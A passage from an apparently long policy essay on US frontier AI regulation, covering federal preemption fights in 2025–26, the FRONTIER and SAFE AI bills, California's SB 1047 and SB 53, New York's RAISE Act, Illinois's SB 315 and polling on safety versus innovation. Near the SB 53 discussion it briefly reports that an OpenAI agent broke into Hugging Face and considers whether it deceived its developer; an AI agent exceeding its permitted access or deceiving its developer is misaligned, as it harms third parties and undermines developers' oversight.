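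The order of events also protected the public, because Congress took power away from the states only after it had created the federal power in 1965 and the department had issued limits in 1966. California's exception mattered in practice, since the state's later standards helped to bring the catalytic converter into use. But in June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of California's waivers under it, including one for a rule phasing out new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

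The episode is good evidence that an industry will accept federal rules to avoid state ones. It is much weaker evidence that a single standard makes an industry more innovative, because nobody knows what carmakers would have built under fifty different state standards.

### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws offered no federal safety duties in return. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a Senate version that instead put federal broadband money at risk for states that regulated AI. Texas had a new AI law, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas leaders feared losing the funds would limit what legislators could do. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called Cruz's plan "federal overreach".

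On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman who had backed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, it failed in a Senate his party controlled.

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 and considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill. Trump backed them, saying overregulation by the states threatened AI investment, according to the Center for American Progress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body with an interest in the outcome, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, S&P Global (2025) reported. The estimate is for a pause without new federal duties, so it doesn't measure what companies would gain by exchanging state rules for strict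 federal ones.

In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. It concludes that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is a political nonstarter. Two defeats in six months support that view, at least for bills that need votes from both parties.

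Trump then acted alone, through an executive order signed on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

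The order could not cancel any state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, an agency using power that Congress has given it, or a court ruling. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president warned them not to. The order had so far given companies little of the promised certainty, because they still had to obey the state laws and now had to guess which ones would survive a lawsuit.

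### The bills of 2026

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, titled the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was a much more serious offer. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The override would have ended after three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have written CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

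Trahan said the draft Great American AI Act would protect people "without smothering American innovation", which is an easy claim to make (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

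The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the safety part of the draft in July, narrowed the override to subjects such as transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, but dropped the three-year limit. It also gave the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

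That power also has a less obvious benefit for companies. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, such an order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give reasons in writing, and the developer could ask for a hearing and later go to court. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, developers had no such procedure. For a company planning a release, these protections may be worth more than relief from a state's reporting deadline. Congress could also grant them without overriding any state law.

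In September 2026 Reuters reported that Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill. As Stan summarises the report, the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, companies could challenge those decisions in court, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests. The bill would impose a heavier duty on developers than the House version and might give them broader relief from state laws in return.

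The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the exception. Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat), Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November 2026, the day Beyer helped launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, and would provide for civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy promises developers clear rules and says the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

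| Proposal | Safety duties | Who enforces | Effect on state laws | Claimed benefit to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | Published plans, incident reports, outside audits | Federal and state attorneys general | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Clarity to invest; little burden |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Overrides a narrower set of laws, with no end date | One clear standard; startups left alone |
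| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Federal government, with appeal to the courts; tester undecided | Overrides state AI laws | Not set out; Cruz has stressed catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Plans, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | Federal government, through penalties and orders | Floor that states may exceed | Clear rules; "responsible AI innovation" |

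None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later step. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the Senate bill within a week, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking advice on its text in late November.

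Senate Democrats are now debating how to set rules for AI quickly in the next Congress, which begins in January, and one senator wants a special committee for the purpose, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

### Losing state rules before federal ones begin

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would override state protections immediately, while the market for independent safety checks that would help replace them would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support this objection. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for safety plans, and existing developers would have a year to publish their plans. For part of that time, a developer might have no enforceable duty under state or federal law to publish a plan. The group also fears that loose drafting could override state laws that protect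 patients and consumers.

The duties may also weaken after they take effect. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers it covers. If a cheaper way to train dangerous models appeared, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the thresholds, and states might be unable to fill the gap in the meantime.

These problems have fairly simple remedies. Congress could delay overriding each state duty until the matching federal one takes effect, as it effectively did with cars. It could also restore the three-year limit, but that would give companies less of the certainty they were promised, because a developer deciding whether to build a data centre wants to know the rules for longer than three years.

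### Where new rules come from

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a "laboratory" and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. AI policy has followed this pattern so far. Trahan's office said the June draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the draft's sponsors were partly copying what states had tried. Permanently overriding state laws would deprive Congress of this source of ideas while the technology is still changing quickly.

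Supporters of one standard can reply that states can't learn much from experiments in preventing catastrophes. If a disaster is rare, fifty states could follow fifty different rules for ten years without finding out which one worked. This is true of disasters, but states can learn other things sooner, such as whether incident reports arrive on time or whether auditors have the skills they need.

Brandeis's phrase "without risk to the rest of the country" also fits frontier AI badly. Obernolte and Trahan point out that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty. A state that blocked a model could deprive everyone of it, including people who had no vote there. Obernolte and Trahan also say that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. This is less persuasive, because someone in Ohio can read a safety plan that California requires, and benefits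 just as much if the plan prevents a cyberattack. A state's laws on how local employers or schools use AI do protect only people in that state, but the June draft would have left those laws alone.

Unlike the states, the federal government has secret intelligence about foreign hackers and can deal with other countries. These are good reasons for federal testing and emergency powers, but weaker reasons for stopping a state from also requiring a published plan.

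Another answer is that states would still help enforce the rules, an arrangement the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan compares to the Clean Air Act. The FRONTIER Act kept this idea. State attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's section-by-section summary (2026). But the Clean Air Act also allowed California to set stricter standards for cars, whereas the June draft would have overridden California's frontier AI law.

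### Votes for and against preemption

Preemption is unpopular with voters, including in polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Opponents have tried to use this. Before the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Advocates who add preemption to make a safety bill easier to pass may therefore lose some of the public support that the safety duties attract.

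Supporters of preemption answer that a popular bill can still fail, and that preemption wins Republican votes and companies' consent. The stalled Senate talks weaken this argument, because the offer included an override of state laws and the two parties still could not agree. Maloy's support for a floor also suggests that not all Republicans want preemption. Many have defended state powers on other subjects, and some of the loudest opponents of the 2025 moratorium were on the right.

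The argument will probably continue in the next Congress. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats who want strong federal duties will have to offer something in return, and many companies and Republican leaders have asked for relief from state laws. Democrats could offer less than full preemption, with a law modelled on the 1967 exception that lets one or two states with frontier laws keep and strengthen them but stops other states from adding different ones. Developers would then face two or three sets of rules instead of one, which would add little to their costs if they can already meet the strictest set with a single programme.

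## Changing the bill as well as the message: California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which most of the federal bills would override, was the second attempt by its sponsor, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The two bills are the closest thing AI policy has to a paired comparison, because they had the same state, sponsor and governor but different outcomes. Wiener promoted both as good for innovation, but SB 53 required far less of developers.

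### What changed between the bills

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to secure such a model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, take reasonable measures to stop it from causing critical harm, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance under standards set by a new state board. If a model caused death or serious damage, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

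SB 53 began in early 2025 as a small bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). In July Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed a dozen or so ways the bill had since been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The amendments dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. Another change broadened the bill. A risk now counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas the committee's analysis of an earlier version gave a threshold of 100 deaths.

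| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Required and published; the developer decides what it promises |
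| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; full shutdown must be possible | No such duties |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | State could sue over harm or an imminent threat | No new liability |
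| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The first bill would have required developers to prevent harm, while the second requires them to explain how they try to prevent it and to do what they say. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to the full set of duties.

### Innovation as a reason to veto and a reason to sign

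Wiener was already using pro-innovation language in 2024. SB 1047's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. His launch announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" and no new duties for startups. It also argued that people have to trust a new technology before they will adopt it widely. Wiener's earlier proposal, SB 294, had paired strong liability with a promise to keep California at the centre of AI innovation, according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

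Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" for the public's benefit. His main objection, though, was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even when it was doing something trivial. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

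A year later, the Office of the Governor of California said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the new law would build public trust and "spur innovation". The office also celebrated the law by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, a figure Newsom had used to introduce his veto in 2024.

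Supporters of SB 53 made claims of very different strength. Senator Scott Wiener made the weaker claim, that the bill would demonstrate that "safety does not stifle success". The head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, made the stronger one in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's collection of endorsements: "Smart guardrails don't slow innovation—they supercharge it." Neither offered evidence for his claim.

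The signing announcement also has a line headed "Innovation", which describes CalCompute. That programme might well help startups and universities, but the benefit would not depend on the law's safety duties. It also needs legislators to fund it, and its first product is a report on how to build the cluster. Putting it in the bill let supporters describe the whole bill as pro-innovation, but Wiener had done the same with SB 1047, and the governor still vetoed it.

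### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to study how California should regulate frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025, their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" policy, under which the state relies on developers' knowledge of their own systems but has someone independent check it.

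On innovation, the report mostly argues that transparency adds little burden because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. It also says that AI companies are not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. If that is right, companies can disclose more without innovating less. This argument resembles Porter's claim that factories overlook easy savings. The report cites an index that scored 14 leading developers on transparency in 2024 and gave them an average of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks. The low score shows that companies could disclose more, but not that they could do so without slowing innovation.

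The report's main example is the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968 despite the industry's opposition. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the requirement did not make American carmakers less competitive or cars unaffordable. They cite no study for this, though it is plausible. The comparison is less helpful for catastrophic risk, because a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Bommasani and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

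Another argument is that secrecy eventually hurts business. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. But they had sold cigarettes profitably for more than four decades after strong evidence emerged, so a company that cared only about money might draw the opposite lesson.

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the report also recorded that the evidence of danger had grown between the veto and mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

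### Why Newsom signed the second bill

New framing is the weakest explanation, since the framing was hardly new. If anything, innovation was more prominent in SB 1047, which had the word in its title, than in SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

Weaker content is a much better explanation, but Newsom's stated reasons don't fully fit it. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated by size. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added one based on revenue, which made size matter even more. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out in a joint letter, quoting the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, but Newsom still signed the bill. SB 53 left out the liability, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which suggests that these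 had mattered more than the veto message implied.

The companies' positions changed too, for much the same reason. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than on the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for his improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Other trade groups opposed it outright, and some large companies put millions into a late campaign against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. The industry was still split over the bill when Newsom signed it.

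The expert report probably made it easier for Newsom to change course, but it seems to have done more to justify a law than to determine its contents. Newsom (2025) called it "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. The legislature followed the report's recommendations selectively. The working group had strongly favoured independent checks on developers' safety claims, but the final amendments removed the audits.

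The failure of the federal moratorium on state AI laws may also have helped. In 2024 Newsom could point to the US AI Safety Institute as a sign that the federal government was working on the problem. By September 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the institute and narrowed its mission, and Congress had tried to block state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. Newsom's office said SB 53 was particularly important because the federal government had failed to produce a sensible policy.

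The dates don't help separate these causes. The working group reported on 17 June 2025, and the Senate struck out the moratorium on 1 July. Wiener announced his new transparency provisions on 9 July, according to Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill. The report supplied the content of those provisions, and the Senate's vote removed the danger that Congress would cancel them immediately.

The lighter requirements were probably necessary for Newsom to sign, and the report and the lack of federal rules probably made signing more attractive. With only two bills and one governor, it's impossible to tell how much each factor contributed. Pro-innovation language is not enough to save a bill, since SB 1047 had plenty of it and was vetoed. But the language may have helped, and a bill without it might never have reached Newsom. Both bills used it, so comparing them can't settle the question.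 That would require presenting the same bill in two different ways.

### Thresholds and disclosure

Two features of SB 53 lowered resistance and have since spread to other states. The first is a threshold that leaves most companies out. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model only has to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Startups therefore have little reason to fight the law, and sponsors can truthfully say it spares them.

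Using revenue to decide which companies are covered weakens the law's safety protections, because revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would escape the main duties. More models may also fall below the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed the attorney general to adjust who was covered, but the final law only requires the state's technology department to recommend changes each year, and legislators can ignore them.

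The second feature is disclosure. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law meets less opposition because it requires little change from these developers, but for the same reason someone might wonder what it achieves. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors.

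However, SB 53 sets no standard for what a safety plan must promise. A developer that makes specific commitments risks a fine for breaking them, so companies may respond by publishing vague plans that are easy to comply with. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, because late amendments limited several categories to events that cause harm. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so such a break-in would probably count under SB 53 only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

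### New York: a stronger bill cut back to match

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before Newsom signed SB 53, and that version was stricter than California's law. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days, and protected whistleblowers who were contractors as well as those who were employees. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

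Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in late 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version, S.8828, shares its definitions, thresholds and structure with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), though the amendments kept the 72-hour deadline.

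New York is some evidence against the view that a light law is a first step towards heavier ones. Once California's governor had signed a light law, it became the obvious compromise for New York, which ended up with a weaker law than its legislature had voted for. The change also helped companies, which could prepare one set of documents for both states.

### Illinois: a stronger law built on the same model

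Illinois went further than California with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act copies most of SB 53 but adds a duty to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins, neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, while the audits that California's legislators dropped would have started in 2030.

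Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains how the audits will work. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state and pay their share of the responsible agency's costs, an arrangement the meatpackers fought hard to avoid in 1906. A federal law can replace the audit requirement only if it also requires independent audits.

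TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection applies more strongly to the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan, whose auditors would have judged whether a catastrophic risk was acceptable. The Illinois auditors only check whether a developer has followed its own plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, said a company could do everything in its plan "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants later laws to have outsiders assess a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

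Even with audits, SB 315 is lighter than SB 1047, since it has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

California's law plausibly made this easier. Auditors need a safety plan to check compliance against, and large developers had been publishing theirs under SB 53 since January. Illinois legislators could copy definitions that companies already worked with, so the only big new expense was the audit. OpenAI told an Illinois committee in April that it preferred federal rules but saw a role for the three states in "advancing aligned frameworks". Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market, enough to set a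 national standard in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", although the laws are mostly consistent with each other.

Events may have mattered just as much. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that the harms it addressed were no longer theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a town's water system, and alluded to Claude Mythos. His message focused on safety, though he added that safeguards let people trust a new technology, as they had with cars and air travel. Politicians tend to describe their bills as responses to the news, so his remarks are weak evidence of why legislators voted as they did. The Hugging Face break-in can't have influenced them, since the legislature had finished with the bill before the break-in became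 an issue.

A better test would be a state that went through the same events without California's law to copy, but no such state exists. The most reasonable reading is that California's law gave legislators something specific to pass, and the events gave them a reason to add to it. New York suggests that the California law alone would not have led legislators to go further, because there it weakened the state's bill. Timing may explain the difference, since New York's governor was negotiating in late 2025, before Mythos and before companies had any experience of operating under SB 53.

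### What SB 53 has cost developers

Supporters of SB 53 promised that it would do little harm to innovation, but California does not yet have official figures to test that claim. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's first reports on it, covering safety incidents, whistleblowers and possible changes to its definitions, are due on 1 January 2027. They may show how many incidents companies have reported, but the law doesn't require any agency to measure what companies spend on compliance or whether the law delays their model releases.

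The indirect evidence mostly favours the low-cost claim. Anthropic had said in advance that it already did most of what SB 53 required. After several months under the law, Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a stricter one in Illinois, which they would probably not have done if SB 53 had been hurting them. The two companies did have to restrict new models in the summer of 2026, but because the federal government insisted, not because of California's rules.

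However, these are two of the richest AI companies in the world, and both already published safety plans. Their comfort with the law is weaker evidence of how it would affect a developer that has just crossed $500 million in revenue and has no safety staff, and it is not evidence for the growth claim. Comparing developers above and below the revenue threshold would be difficult, because few companies train frontier models and one successful product would dominate the result.

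## What message tests show about the public

Survey experiments show people proposals or messages that differ only in ways the researchers have chosen, so they can test the effect of pro-innovation language in a way that was not possible with California's two bills. These experiments and ordinary polls suggest that most people put safety first when they have to choose between safety and innovation. But researchers have hardly studied whether people would like a safety rule more if a politician told them it helped innovation.

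### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, about 2,000 in each of seven countries. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. Each proposal specified whether the rules would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

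People chose about 56 percent of the proposals aimed at safety and 44 percent of those aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. The 56 percent is a share of proposals rather than people, since the same person could pick safety in one pair and innovation in the next. When a pair set safety against innovation, the published figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time. The overall figure is lower because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, so safety could not give either one an advantage.

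Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Proposals aimed at safety scored only about 0.2 points higher than those aimed at innovation, which also scored above the midpoint. Most people therefore seem to have had few objections to rules meant to help innovation, but they leaned towards safety when they had to choose.

The gap was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. The Indian and Chinese gaps were too small for Lundgren and Tallberg to rule out chance, although both became statistically significant without weighting the samples to match each country's population. The two researchers suggest that people in India and China may care more about the growth that technology brings.

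Elites also favoured safety less strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among the elites. Lawmakers and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so arguments about innovation may work better on them than on voters. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from geography. About 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with 13 percent of the American one, so the elite group probably contained more people from the two countries where safety mattered least.

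The experiment asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not about catastrophic risk from frontier models. It also can't test the claim that safety rules help innovation, because each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, and respondents who believe the two go together couldn't express that view.

### How American voters respond to the innovation objection

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. When the only choices were a ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63 to 17.

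The group wrote the questions itself, and the wording of some favored its side. It said mandatory standards would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, but it listed no benefits for the option of no regulation and said that option would put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

Other questions included more of the opposing case. The AI Policy Institute counts eight that asked about federal oversight, with support ranging from 59 to 78 percent. Five of the eight mentioned innovation or the speed of American AI development as a consideration against oversight, according to the full wordings in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

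| What the question offered | For more oversight | Against, or for less | Innovation or speed raised on the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
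| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | No |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

Average support was 66 percent on the questions that raised innovation or speed and 68 percent on those that did not. This comparison is rough, because the questions also described different policies. The institute says it tested some wordings on separate parts of the sample, but it doesn't identify them in the published results. Still, if the innovation objection strongly influenced voters, the gap should have been larger. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* likewise found 62 percent in favour of strict rules "even if it slows innovation".

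The results also help interpret the Quinnipiac poll, in which 91 percent of Americans wanted guardrails that the question didn't define. Support seems to shrink when a pollster names a measure and gives the case against it, but it remains well above half, even for mandatory tests before release, one of the more burdensome measures.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support measures presented as security. The gap was 11 points for export controls, 9 points for national security testing and 6 points for cybersecurity rules for developers. Democrats were 6 points more likely to support government-led standards. The survey had only about 340 Republicans, so the 6-point gaps could be due to chance. On a separate question about which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71 percent of all respondents chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic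 advantage. Only 17 percent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. National advantage was therefore a much more popular kind of opportunity than freedom for AI companies.

The format of a question can hide disagreement between the parties. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people supported shared safety standards with other countries, 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans said yes. The poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (May 2026) instead made people choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans chose to act alone.

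The institute calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. But 50 percent said states should be allowed to regulate until Congress passes a law, and only 20 percent wanted states simply to set their own rules. These answers are strong evidence that voters oppose a moratorium with no federal duties, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they oppose the FRONTIER Act, which would replace some state laws with federal duties.

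### Data centres and the fear of backlash

Supporters of AI safety measures sometimes argue that rules protect the industry from an angry public, which is part of the insurance claim. The institute's questions about data centres come closer to testing this than anything else in the polls. When voters had to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with "AI guardrails", 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose to allow them. Support for the ban fell by 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents each.

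That is a large change, and it suggests that some of the opposition to data centres comes from opposition to unregulated AI. An AI company that wants to build one could reasonably conclude that a safety law would help it get permission.

There are good reasons to doubt this, though. The guardrails included worker retraining and other job protections as well as safety requirements, and voters may have liked the job protections most. People also tend to pick a compromise when a survey offers one, so a promise to limit noise or electricity use might have done just as well. Many communities object to data centres because of energy costs and other local effects, which a frontier safety law would not change. Opposition was still high at 38 percent, and Democrats were evenly split between the ban and the guardrails, at 44 percent each.

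The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a simpler question, without mentioning any rules, and found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. Researchers could build a better test on this question by first telling a random half of the sample that Congress had passed an AI safety law, then asking everyone about a local data centre. If the law reassures people, opposition should be lower in the half that heard about it.

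### Which dangers people find compelling

Advocates who decide to talk about harm still have to choose which harm. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk.

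The survey used best–worst choice. Each of the 1,063 people answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than as worst, and zero if they pick it equally often as both. This works better than asking people to rate each message, because many would give high marks to all of them.

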